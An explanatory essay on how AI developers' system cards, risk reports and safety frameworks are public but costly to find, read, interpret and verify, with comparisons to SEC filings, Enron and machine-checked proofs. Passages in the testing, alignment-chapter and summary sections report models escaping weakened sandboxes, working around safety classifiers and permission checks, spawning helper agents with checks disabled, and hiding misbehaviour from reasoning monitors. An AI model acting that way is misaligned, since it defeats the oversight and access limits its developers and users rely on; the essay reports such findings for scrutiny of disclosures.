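# AI developers' disclosures that are public but costly to understand or verify

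## What AI developers publish about their models

Companies that build large AI models publish technical documents about them, usually on the day of release. At several companies the main document is the system card, a long report on what the model can do, how it behaved in safety tests and what safeguards the company has applied. Companies also publish shorter summaries, separate risk reports and standing safety policies. Almost all of this is free to download, but much of it is hard to use. A reader may need hours to find a fact, specialist training to understand its implications, and money or special access to verify it. *Costly disclosure* is published information that outsiders can use only with substantial effort, expertise or expense.

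For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, states that the company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, from a model acting against the intentions of the people who built it or use it) as "low rather than very low". The statement is on the first page of the summary, near the end of a paragraph that starts with chemical and biological weapons, but the summary doesn't define either grade or give a number. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after "recent incident disclosures", which it does not name at that point, and refers readers to its August 2026 Risk Report, released with redactions, for the discussion.

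Ten weeks later Anthropic released the successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. That was the worse of two recent grades, but only someone who had read the September card would know this, and most people would find "low" reassuring.

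### The documents

The model card came first, proposed in 2019 by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Google researchers. *Google Gemini's frenzied AI releases seem to sideline AI safety reports*, an article on the news site Android Police, explains that a model should come with a card giving its performance metrics, safety tests and potential uses. The card is usually compared to the nutrition label on food. *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read*, a 2025 newsletter post, repeats that comparison and complains that competition has led the leading developers to drop the architecture details such a label ought to carry and to write mostly about safety testing instead.

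Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, still calls these documents model cards. Its *Model cards* page describes them as "simple, structured overviews" of how it designed and evaluated a model, and in the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) it promises "essential information", including known limitations and safety performance. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed a recent card in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It covered the types of training data, the hardware, the products in which the model is available, benchmark scores, intended uses and a knowledge cutoff of March 2026. The limitations it listed were those common to frontier models, such as hallucinations, plus occasional slowdowns. Google reported that the results of adversarial testing "satisfied required launch thresholds". A prospective customer can read such a card quickly, but the safety evidence is in a companion report about fifteen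 times as long, which Mowshowitz thought was probably for diehards and technical staff.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish most of their evidence about each major release in a single system card. Each company writes its own cards and keeps revising them after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, the day it released the model, and by September 29 the change log had six entries. In one, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

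Names for these documents vary across the field, so it is safer to identify a document by its contents than by its title. A LessWrong review of the September Claude card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, calls the same document a "200+ page model card" in one paragraph and a system card in the next. Meta calls its version a Safety & Preparedness Report.

In a risk report, a developer states how dangerous it thinks its models are and argues that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic publishes its risk reports separately from its system cards. Each new system card then describes what the new model changes, in a section headed "Updates to claims and core argument", so a reader needs the earlier report to know what the claims were. Google DeepMind's equivalent has covered a single model, as with the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

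The fourth document, the company safety framework, is a policy that applies to one model after another. In it, a company names the capabilities it would regard as dangerous and commits to precautions if a model reaches them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, two years after the first. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up unprecedented new ones. The cards use these terms, and a reader who doesn't know that Critical is the top of a danger scale could mistake OpenAI's announcement that Astra is its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity for praise of the product.

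Developers first published information about their models voluntarily, and their promises to do so were weak. Google repeated its promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, but Fortune (2025) reported the following April that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model. The EU's AI Act also requires documentation, some of it for regulators instead of the public. Developers still choose whether to publish much of what is in a system card, including most capability scores and everything on the model's welfare.

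### The vocabulary of testing

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery, described by Help Net Security, is a simple example that measures how many of 1,829 already public software vulnerabilities a model can find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%.

CVE Rediscovery is also a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way so that different models can be compared. Since nobody outside Anthropic knows how hard the vulnerabilities were, the 89.6% is informative only alongside a *baseline*, or comparison score. Here the baseline is 81.3%, the score of another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5. Baselines can also come from human experts, an older model or a rival's model, and the choice affects how good the new score looks. Mowshowitz accuses Google of selecting baselines in the Gemini 4 Argon report, comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some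 measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others so that Argon always came out ahead.

*Elicitation* covers the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Anthropic switched off the safeguards on Opus 5.5 for the vulnerability test; with them on, the score would partly have measured how often they were triggered. Elicitation settings are easy to get wrong, even for the model's developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, first reported that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, at "max effort". Two days later Anthropic corrected this to "high effort", a lower setting.

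Tests of what a model *tends* to do are also easy to misread. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. The testers designed the scenarios to encourage escape, so neither figure is a rate of escape in ordinary use. Similarly, OpenAI built the safety benchmarks in the Astra card from conversations that its existing models were handling badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

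### Inside one system card

A system card mixes different kinds of claims, often within a paragraph. Some are measurements, such as a score or a rate. Some describe a process, such as how the company gathered its training data. Others are the company's judgements about what the measurements imply about risk. Samadi, in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, argues that a card becomes serious when an outsider can follow the steps from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the outsider has only a summary of the company's conclusions.

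The September Claude card has eight chapters and an appendix. It covers one model in two configurations. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has fewer. Anthropic notes throughout which configuration it tested.

Chapter 1 is nearly all about process and gives readers little to calculate or test. Anthropic writes that it trained the model on "a proprietary mix" of public internet data, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It also writes that its web crawler follows site owners' instructions and that it ran most of the evaluations in-house.

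In chapter 2, Anthropic applies its Responsible Scaling Policy and makes the card's weightiest judgements. It concludes that the model has reached a threshold called CB-1, at which a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of CB-2, at which a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon.

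Such a verdict draws on many measurements but does not follow mechanically from them. For example, Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), quotes an exercise from the card for the 5.2 models in which teams worked on biological and chemical scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but reasonably asks what kind of higher number would have changed it.

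The third chapter, on cyber, reports four capability tests, followed by tests of the safeguards. It also states, as does the summary, that Anthropic has "not found evidence" of a critical-severity jailbreak, a way of prompting the model past its protections. How reassuring this is depends on how hard people looked, so the accompanying description of the search matters as much as the result.

Chapters 4 and 5 cover harmful requests, first in conversation and then when the model acts as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. Anthropic reports both good and bad results. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. In a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic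 classified the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated (models now score too near the top to be distinguished) and the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but readers would misunderstand the result if they saw only the score, which suggests that the model had reached a danger threshold, or only the classification, which leaves the score out.

Chapter 6, on alignment, is the longest. Its evidence includes an automated audit of the model's behaviour and Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of the model. In that monitoring, Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks and, very rarely, launching helper agents with the checks disabled. Together, these behaviours appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That figure is a measurement, but Anthropic's explanation that the model was trying to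 finish the user's task and had no independent goal is an interpretation. The chapter also reports that an outside tester saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic's rating of this incident as low severity is also a judgement. Unusually for a corporate document, the chapter includes sections on the audit's blind spots and on how far to trust the assessment as a whole.

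Chapter 7, on model welfare, offers the most unusual evidence. Anthropic interviewed the model about its circumstances and measured how positive its answers were, but the concern the model raised most often was that such answers may be positive only because of its training. Chapter 8 reports many benchmark scores in coding, mathematics, office work and the life sciences. Anthropic generally took the scores for competitors' models from those companies' own publications or from public leaderboards, and ran the tests itself only in some cases. The appendix contains the welfare interview questions and the blocklist for one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, both of which someone repeating the tests would want.

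Knowing one system card helps only partly with reading the next, because the layout can change. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) list the assessment against the Preparedness Framework as chapter 10, starting on page 71. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published eleven weeks later, the assessment comes directly after the opening material. Wording is a more reliable guide than layout, because certain verbs mark where a company moves from reporting a test to stating a conclusion. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI writing that it "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement and that its sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, does not. Anthropic uses "judge" and "assess".

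In September, Anthropic said publicly that it had become less certain its models were safe, but in terms that few people outside the field could evaluate. This leaves open how much a developer helps outsiders when it publishes something few of them can use.

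## Information withheld and information that is public but costly

An outsider may lack a fact about an AI model because the developer has withheld it, or because it is in a published document that the outsider can't find, follow or check. The immediate result is the same, but the outsider has different options in each case.

*Withheld information* is information that a developer holds and has not released. Outsiders can estimate it, sometimes well, but no amount of reading, expertise or money on their side will produce it. Published information is always obtainable at some finite cost. For a given reader, that cost has four parts:

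total cost = finding cost + reading cost + interpretation cost + verification cost

Finding the information takes effort, because a reader must learn that it exists and then locate it. Reading the document takes time. Interpreting a statement, or working out what it implies, takes expertise and work, and verifying that it is true takes effort, money or access. A reader uses the information only if it is worth more to them than everything these four steps require.

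Both sides of that comparison vary from reader to reader. A virologist and a bank's purchasing manager reading the same chapter on biological weapons need very different amounts of effort to understand it, and they stand to gain different things from it. A reader can save the effort of checking a claim by skipping that step, but then learns only that the company made the claim. Readers also have to guess a paragraph's value before reading it, and those who don't know it exists never make the comparison.

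### Sharing the cost

Suppose that a fact in a system card is worth $500 to each of 20 companies considering buying access to the model, and that extracting it takes $2,000 of a specialist's time. No company will spend $2,000 on a $500 fact, so none of them learns it, even though it is worth $10,000 to them in total. An intermediary (a person, organisation or program that reads or checks disclosures on behalf of others) can do the work once and sell the answer to all 20 for $100 each, which covers the $2,000 and leaves each company $400 better off. Even four customers paying the full $500 would cover the intermediary's costs.

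In practice, if each of the 20 companies spends $50 of staff time reading the intermediary's summary, the $8,000 gain falls to $7,000. A worse problem is that one customer can pass the summary to the other 19 for free, and an intermediary that expects this may never write one.

If the developer had withheld the fact, the 20 companies could still pool $10,000, but they couldn't buy the fact with it. They could pay for an estimate, or for lawyers and lobbyists to press for its release. They would get the fact only if somebody with access revealed it.

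### Why accountants doubt that filings are public

Accounting researchers have studied this problem for longer than anyone in AI, because stock market investors are supposed to rely on public filings. *Disclosure Processing Costs, Investors’ Information Choice, and Equity Market Outcomes* (Blankespoor, deHaan and Marinovic, 2019) reviews that literature and divides the use of a filing into three steps. *Awareness* is learning that a disclosure exists, for instance by monitoring EDGAR, the online database of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Acquisition* is obtaining the report and extracting a figure from it. *Integration* is working out what the figure implies for the company's value.

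These correspond roughly to finding, reading and interpretation, though the review notes that the lines between them can be blurry. It has no separate step for verification, probably because auditors check company accounts and the law punishes false ones, so investors seldom have to verify them alone. System cards don't yet come with that kind of audit. Separating the steps is useful because the remedies differ. For example, making a filing easier to get helps people find and read it but does little to help them interpret it.

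The main argument of the review by Blankespoor and colleagues is that filings are not "truly 'public'", even though anyone can download them. In the classic theory of efficient markets, public information costs nothing to process, so prices reflect it at once and nobody can profit from studying it. Yet whole industries make a living from studying filings. If studying them is costly, prices have to lag behind the filings by enough for investors to recover that cost. Otherwise investors would lose money on the work and stop, and prices would no longer reflect what they used to find. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made this argument in 1980 about private information, and Blankespoor and colleagues apply it to public filings. They conclude that learning from a filing is an economic choice, like the choice to acquire private information.

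Attention is also limited. When many companies announce earnings on the same day, even sophisticated investors have to divide their attention among them. Readers of system cards have a similar difficulty, because Anthropic and OpenAI each replaced a long September card with a new one within eleven weeks.

The comparison with investors is imperfect because an investor who finds something in a filing can trade on it, and the profit pays for the reading. Someone who finds a weak safety argument in a system card usually can't sell the discovery, and most of the benefit goes to other people. System cards therefore probably get less scrutiny than company accounts that take the same effort to read.

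### The reading room

Until 2020 the SEC kept one important kind of filing, Form 144, on paper. Shareholders with close ties to a company must file it if they plan to sell more than 5,000 restricted shares, or more than $50,000 worth, within three months. Lynch, Taylor and Larcker described the system in a *Comment Letter on Rule 144 Holding Period and Form 144 Filings* (2021), posted on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Filers sent in 99.3% of the forms on paper, over 700,000 of them between 2001 and 2020. The SEC did not scan them but kept them for 90 days in a public reading room in Washington, where data vendors sent couriers every few days to make copies for paying clients. On its *Public Documents* page, the SEC at one time listed the viewing hours for these forms as Wednesdays from 10am to 3:30pm and asked visitors to get in touch first.

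In April 2020 the SEC closed the room because of COVID-19 and began posting scans on its website. Levy (2026) used this change as a natural experiment in *Hidden Mandatory Disclosure*. Before the change, the market did not react to the paper forms, either at once or later. Afterwards, trading volume rose by roughly 10% on the days following a filing.

Levy also compared officers and directors, who already had to report their trades electronically on another form, with insiders who filed only the paper form, such as people who had invested before the company went public. Before the change, the paper-only filers timed their sales suspiciously well and avoided losses of about 12.25% over the following year. Once the scans went online, that advantage fell to zero, the same as for officers and directors. Levy estimates that the paper-only filers avoided $3.8 billion in losses between 2016 and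 2019, at the expense of less informed investors.

A subscription to the vendors' data cost about $30,000 a year, which is very little for an investment fund. Levy therefore attributes the silence to funds not knowing that the forms were worth monitoring. The thesis version, *Hidden Mandatory Disclosure* (Lynch, 2023), uses 50,000 digitised filings from 2018 to 2021 and reaches the same conclusion. Many SEC officials told Levy that they had not known about the forms or were not monitoring them, and the agency brought its first insider-trading case using Form 144 data only after the scans appeared.

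Markets were unusual in April 2020, so the rise in trading volume would be weak evidence by itself. The comparison between insiders is better evidence because both groups were selling in the same conditions. It is less certain that awareness explains the whole effect, because posting the scans also made the forms free, and $30,000 was a real barrier for a small investor.

The vendors had customers, and Lynch, Taylor and Larcker mention one likely group, stockbrokers looking for wealthy clients. The vendors had therefore already spread the cost of collecting the forms across many buyers, but those buyers apparently weren't using the data to trade. The arithmetic of the 20 companies shows when extracting a fact is worthwhile, but the people who would gain most may not notice that it is.

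### Who should do the work

*Science as an open enterprise* (2012), a report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, argues that merely disclosing data has "very little value per se" and sets four tests for what it calls intelligent openness. Data must be *accessible*, which includes being easy to find, and *intelligible* to the people who want to scrutinise them. They must also be *assessable*, so that those people can judge how reliable the claims are and who made them, and *usable*, so that others can reuse them, often for another purpose.

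The first two tests match the finding and interpretation costs fairly well. A Royal Society (2014) consultation response lists "discoverable" as a separate test. Assessability is a looser standard than verification, because a reader might assess a claim by asking who funded the work and whether the authors are competent, without repeating any of the work. The 2012 report says that often only an expert can judge even this much, and that everyone else relies on peer review. Usability has no counterpart among the four costs. A system card could be easy to find, read, understand and check, and still be useless to a researcher who wants the individual test results in machine-readable form.

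According to the Royal Society, the results of the tests depend on the audience. A drug regulator has well-defined rules for the data it needs from a clinical trial, but the same data may mean little to a patients' support group. Data can also be valuable to people who will never understand them. During an outbreak of a dangerous strain of *E. coli* in Germany in 2011, scientists released a draft genome under an open licence. Within a week, specialists on four continents had used it to file two dozen reports, in time to help contain the outbreak, though hardly any of the people at risk could have read the genome.

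Properly preparing data for scrutiny costs between 1 and 10% of research funding, according to *An intelligently open enterprise* (2012), a blog post by a member of the group behind the report. The publisher pays this only once. In the earlier example, if the developer spent $2,000 on setting out the fact clearly, the 20 companies wouldn't need to find or trust an intermediary. Developers presumably don't do this more often because they would bear the cost while readers got the benefit.

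### Puzzles, mysteries and Enron

Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, draws a related distinction between puzzles and mysteries in Smithsonian's *Risks and Riddles*. A puzzle, such as how many missiles the Soviet Union had, has a definite answer, and people fail to solve it because they lack information. A mystery has no definite answer because it depends on the future interaction of many factors, and it often comes with too much information.

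Treverton's business example is Enron, the American energy trader that went bankrupt in December 2001. About a year before the scandal, several financial analysts worked through the company's enormous financial statements and realised that it had not yet earned the profits it was reporting and that its actual cash flow was close to nil. When they raised this with Enron, the company flew its accounting team to Dallas to meet them. A group of students had warned even earlier that Enron might be manipulating its earnings, according to a passage from a Malcolm Gladwell essay reproduced on the blog Bayesian Heresy (2007). Their report had "Sell" in bold on the first page and was on the website of Cornell University's business school from then on. Enron's shares stood at $48 at the time and nearly doubled over the next two years.

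Gladwell concluded that more disclosure would hardly have helped. Enron had some 3,000 special-purpose entities (side companies used in its financial deals), and if the paperwork for each ran to 1,000 pages, full disclosure would have meant three million pages. Talking Biz News' *Nocera has a problem with Gladwell's Enron story* (2007) reports a reply by Joe Nocera, a New York Times columnist. He said that prosecutors had charged Enron's executives with lying, and that no one could have found the lies by reading the accounts more closely. On one conference call, for instance, former chief executive Jeffrey Skilling had skipped the scripted remarks about trouble in the broadband business.

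Gladwell and Nocera are both right, but about different facts. A skilled reader could work out the weak cash flow from Enron's accounts, but not the state of its broadband business. Sometimes Enron disclosed part of a topic and withheld the rest. Its filings mentioned its partnerships with Andrew Fastow, its chief financial officer, but not how much he made from them. An inquiry by outside directors later put the sum at $30 million (CNN/Money, *Enron scathed in report*, 2002) and found that management had worked hard to tell shareholders as little as possible about the partnerships.

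Even after Enron collapsed, skilled readers with good reason to search the public filings missed some insider trades. *Insider Trading by Other Means* (Avci, Schipani and colleagues, 2025) describes $50 million of trades by Enron insiders that appear in those filings. No indictment, civil complaint or news report mentioned these trades, although prosecutors and journalists used the same filings to identify many others.

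Treverton's puzzles and mysteries don't map neatly onto withheld and costly information. A test score on page 71 of a system card is a puzzle piece, because it has a definite value that a patient reader will find. Whether a model will behave safely once millions of people are using it is much more like a mystery. A developer could publish everything it has on that question and readers would still disagree about the answer, because the developer doesn't know it either. The developer could fix the bad writing or missing context that makes a system card hard to interpret, but it can't remove the difficulty that comes from this kind of uncertainty.

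### Hard cases

Most documents contain both published and withheld information, so the definitions work only for a specific piece of information at a specific time.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Downloading them is easy, but nobody can learn anything useful by reading them. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and test it, so its behaviour is costly to discover but not withheld. The developer's records of what it trained the model on remain withheld unless it releases those too.

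A company may also publish a conclusion but withhold the evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems in mathematics, but did not say which ones. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that some mathematicians complained they could hardly verify such claims without the proofs. The announcement was easy to find, read and understand, but outsiders could not verify it because OpenAI was withholding the proofs.

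A redaction shows that text is missing, and often roughly how much, but the text itself is withheld. It remains withheld from the public even if the developer has shown it to an outside evaluator, although the evaluator's opinion may then be useful.

The information in a late system card is at first withheld, then public but costly to understand or verify. Google published its safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the release, and Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* notes an argument that Google's promise to publish didn't require it to do so sooner. In the meantime, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had done any safety testing. The results had lost some of their value by the time they were published, because people had already been using the model for weeks.

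OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. This case is harder to classify because OpenAI may have run safety tests and withheld the results, or it may have had no results to withhold. Outsiders could test GPT-4.1 themselves, but that wouldn't tell them what OpenAI knew when it released the model.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate a model's training compute, the amount of calculation that went into it, when the developer withholds the figure. Suppose they know the developer used 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. They guess that the training run lasted between 60 and 120 days and that the chips averaged between 30% and 50% of their top speed. Multiplying the low guesses gives about 3 × 10^25 operations, and multiplying the high ones gives about 10 × 10^25. This range would be enough to show that the model was covered by a law that applied above 10^25 operations,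 but not by one that applied above 5 × 10^25. More research might narrow the range, but the result would still be an estimate. If the developer had published the figure in a footnote on page 180, outsiders could have found the figure itself by searching the document.

### Proofs that are easy to check and hard to follow

Recent mathematics by AI systems shows that people can check a claim without first understanding it. The effort needed to check a claim can be almost completely independent of the effort needed to understand it.

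On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, around 45% of them came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts the code only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so nobody has to follow the argument to check the proof. The kernel can contain bugs, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in another.

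One of OpenAI's earlier proofs builds on the work of Henry Yuen, a specialist who describes the result in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. Yuen presumes the proof is correct, since there is supposedly a Lean version, but expects to need some time to digest it. Yuen also calls OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque".

A more extreme case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20. He found it with the help of the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code in place of a conventional proof. The non-profit that develops Lean ran its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would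 need about 590 days to read all the code, and would probably not understand much of it.

Lean, however, removes less of the work of interpretation than this suggests. The kernel confirms that the code proves the statement written in it, but somebody still has to check that this statement is the theorem in the paper. According to a passage from the Xena post, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mathstodon, around 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, and the main theorem in the accompanying code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed more, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code proved the main result. Reading one formal statement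 is far less work than following a whole proof, though it takes someone who knows both Lean and the subject.

For the manuscripts without Lean code, mathematicians have to do the checking themselves. OpenAI has already retracted three of those because of a sign error.

Many claims in system cards are easy to understand but hard to verify. One is that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of a set of known software vulnerabilities. To verify this, an outsider would need access to the model and would have to rerun the test.

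OpenAI's release also contained less than mathematicians had asked for. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory panel of mathematicians had urged companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind such results. OpenAI estimated the computing power but did not name the model or publish the prompts. The missing details don't affect whether a proof is valid, but they matter a great deal to anyone who wants to know how capable the model is and how much human help it had. The release is therefore a costly disclosure for mathematicians, but it withholds much of the information that is important for assessing the model.

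### Is the difference only one of degree?

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that the two conditions differ only in degree. If a document is long and obscure enough, nobody will ever use it. Withheld facts come out when employees leak them or courts order their release, so in a sense they too are hard to obtain rather than unavailable.

The sceptic is right about a single reader on a single day. A pension fund that bought shares from a well-informed insider in 2018 gained nothing from a form that lay in a room in Washington. The sceptic is also right about readers as a group if extracting a fact costs more than it is worth to all of them combined. In the earlier example, if extracting the fact cost $12,000, no intermediary would do it for 20 companies that together valued it at $10,000.

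But that could change without the developer's consent. Ten more interested companies would raise the combined value to $15,000, or better software might cut the cost to $6,000, and the work would then be worth paying for. Neither change would help outsiders learn a withheld fact. They can spend money on a lawsuit or on cultivating sources, but a judge or an employee decides whether they get the fact, and they can't overcome a refusal by working harder.

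Publishing also exposes a company to scrutiny it could avoid by withholding the information. One competent reader can find a bad argument in a system card and tell everyone else, and the company can't choose who that reader is. But even when a developer hasn't written a document to defeat such readers, one may not turn up for a long time, or others may not listen. The forms in Washington went largely unexamined for decades, and investors kept buying Enron shares for two years after the students told them to sell.

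## Finding and reading a system card

Competent readers are less likely to read a document that takes most of a working day. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, a post on the newsletter Free Systems, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards totaling roughly 476,000 words. They put the average system card at about 30,700 words.

The two figures can't cover the same documents, because 22 cards averaging 30,700 words would total about 675,000. The average must leave out the shorter model cards. At most 15 of the 22 can be system cards, and 14 is more plausible because the other eight would then be model cards averaging just under 6,000 words. The project's website lists the GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words, and Campsie and colleagues report that it is OpenAI's longest in the collection. Every OpenAI card in the collection is therefore shorter than the average, and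 Anthropic's cards, the longest of any developer's, raise that average.

Adults typically read non-fiction at about 240 words a minute, which gives the following times.

| Document | Length | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Card of a popular model on Hugging Face | 450 to 480 words | 2 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 28,000 words | just under 2 hours |
| Average system card in the Free Systems collection | 30,700 words | just over 2 hours |
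| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | at least 210 pages, perhaps 50,000 words | 3½ hours |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 319 pages, about 80,000 words | 5½ hours |
| All 22 documents in the collection | 476,000 words | 33 hours |

The first row comes from *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The median card had 451 words among the most downloaded models and 483 among the most liked. The page count for Fable 5's card comes from Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The card's word count is an estimate based on a web copy of about 517,000 characters. The estimate for Fable 5.1 assumes the same number of words per page. All the times are for reading straight through, and someone who stops to work out the tables could easily need twice as long.

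Most of this growth is recent. According to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), the June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 had six pages of assessment, while the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview had more than 200. But Anthropic's September card is about a third shorter than its June one. Page counts are a poor way to compare companies, because OpenAI publishes the Astra card both as one long web page and in a version with page numbers, and Google puts most of its safety evidence in a companion report.

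Developers also publish system cards frequently. Of the 28 models on the Free Systems website, 24 came out between February and September 2026. Anthropic released seven of those, all after the end of March, so keeping up with that company alone meant reading roughly one card a month.

Few people need to read a whole system card, and developers provide summaries for those who don't. The September Claude card starts with a four-page summary, and OpenAI's Astra card starts with seven numbered points. The fifth is bad news: Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, so monitors that read this reasoning may miss misbehaviour. Either opening is worth ten minutes of reading. Readers have more difficulty when the summary doesn't answer their specific question.

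### Scattered information

The same kind of information can appear under many names. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face and the documentation of five frontier models (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5). It found 947 different section names. After grouping similar names with matching software, it counted 97 names for information about using a model, 52 for evaluation, 38 for training and eight for the licence.

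The 100 Hugging Face cards probably account for most of the 947, so the count is weak evidence about system cards. A person would also recognise many of the 97 usage headings as the same thing, so the variation matters more to someone searching a long document for a word or writing a program to extract the same section from every developer's card.

Developers also choose different topics to cover. Mamirov and colleagues found that Meta's documentation for Llama 4 emphasised environmental footprint, among other things, while xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and possible misuse. A reader who fails to find a topic may have searched for the wrong word, or the developer may have left it out. Readers have to go through the whole document to be sure that a topic is missing, so confirming an omission takes the most work.

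Some of the answer may be in another document. Within the first 22 pages of the September Claude card, Anthropic refers readers to three other sources. Its August Risk Report explains why the company considers the remaining risk from known chemical and biological weapons low but not negligible. Its Frontier Compliance Framework describes how it uses outside experts, and earlier system cards explain how several of the virology tests work. This spares regular readers some repetition, but someone reading their first card has to find the other documents too.

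### One question in two documents

*Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, from the newsletter tairc, describes a hypothetical team reviewing an AI product. The supplier has sent a model card, a system card and a technical evaluation report, but the team still can't tell which model the testers used or whether the results apply to the version it would be buying. Trying to answer this basic question from two of the September cards shows how much work it takes.

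A reader who wants to know which version of the model Anthropic tested for biological and chemical risk won't find the answer in the card's four-page summary. On page 12, Anthropic says that evaluations used the final snapshot (the version of the model at the end of training) unless it specifies otherwise. On page 15, in the chapter on catastrophic risks, it says that all the evaluations "in this section" used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Most readers would stop there and conclude that Anthropic had tested the released model.

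Two pages later, Anthropic says it ran the biological and chemical tests on several snapshots of the model. Several scores come from an earlier "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual refusals. Page 19 adds that participants in the human-run exercises generally used such a version too. Only the automated tests for novel weapons definitely used the final version.

A reader therefore needs four passages spread over eight pages to get the full answer, and one who stops at the second will get it wrong. Anthropic may have meant "this section" to cover only the short summary of findings in which the sentence appears, but a newcomer can't know that. Anthropic had a good reason to use the earlier version, since refusals would have lowered the scores, and it calls that version representative. Even a reader who accepts all of this might want to know that an earlier version was used before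 relying on the scores.

In the Astra card, the corresponding question is mostly about safeguards. OpenAI ran its main benchmark of difficult conversations without system-level safeguards, which are the protections added around the model in its products. For conversations about self-harm and violence, it also reports results with one of these safeguards on. It tested behaviour towards users under 18 with the protections for that age group on. The jailbreak tests, in the next chapter, were again run without system-level safeguards.

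That is also four passages, and a reader comparing Astra with older models needs a fifth, in which OpenAI warns that the older models' scores may come from later versions than the ones it originally launched. OpenAI added a sixth to the change log on September 22 because it had updated some of its alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Each passage is clear enough on its own, but none identifies which training snapshot OpenAI tested, the detail that mattered in Anthropic's case.

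### Decisive facts in small print

In April 2025, Meta launched its Llama 4 models and advertised a high score for one of them, Maverick, on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Meta noted in the announcement that the score came from an experimental chat version. The version people could download was different and ranked far lower when LMArena later listed it. Although Meta had disclosed which version was tested, readers who overlooked the note would have attributed its score to the version they could download.

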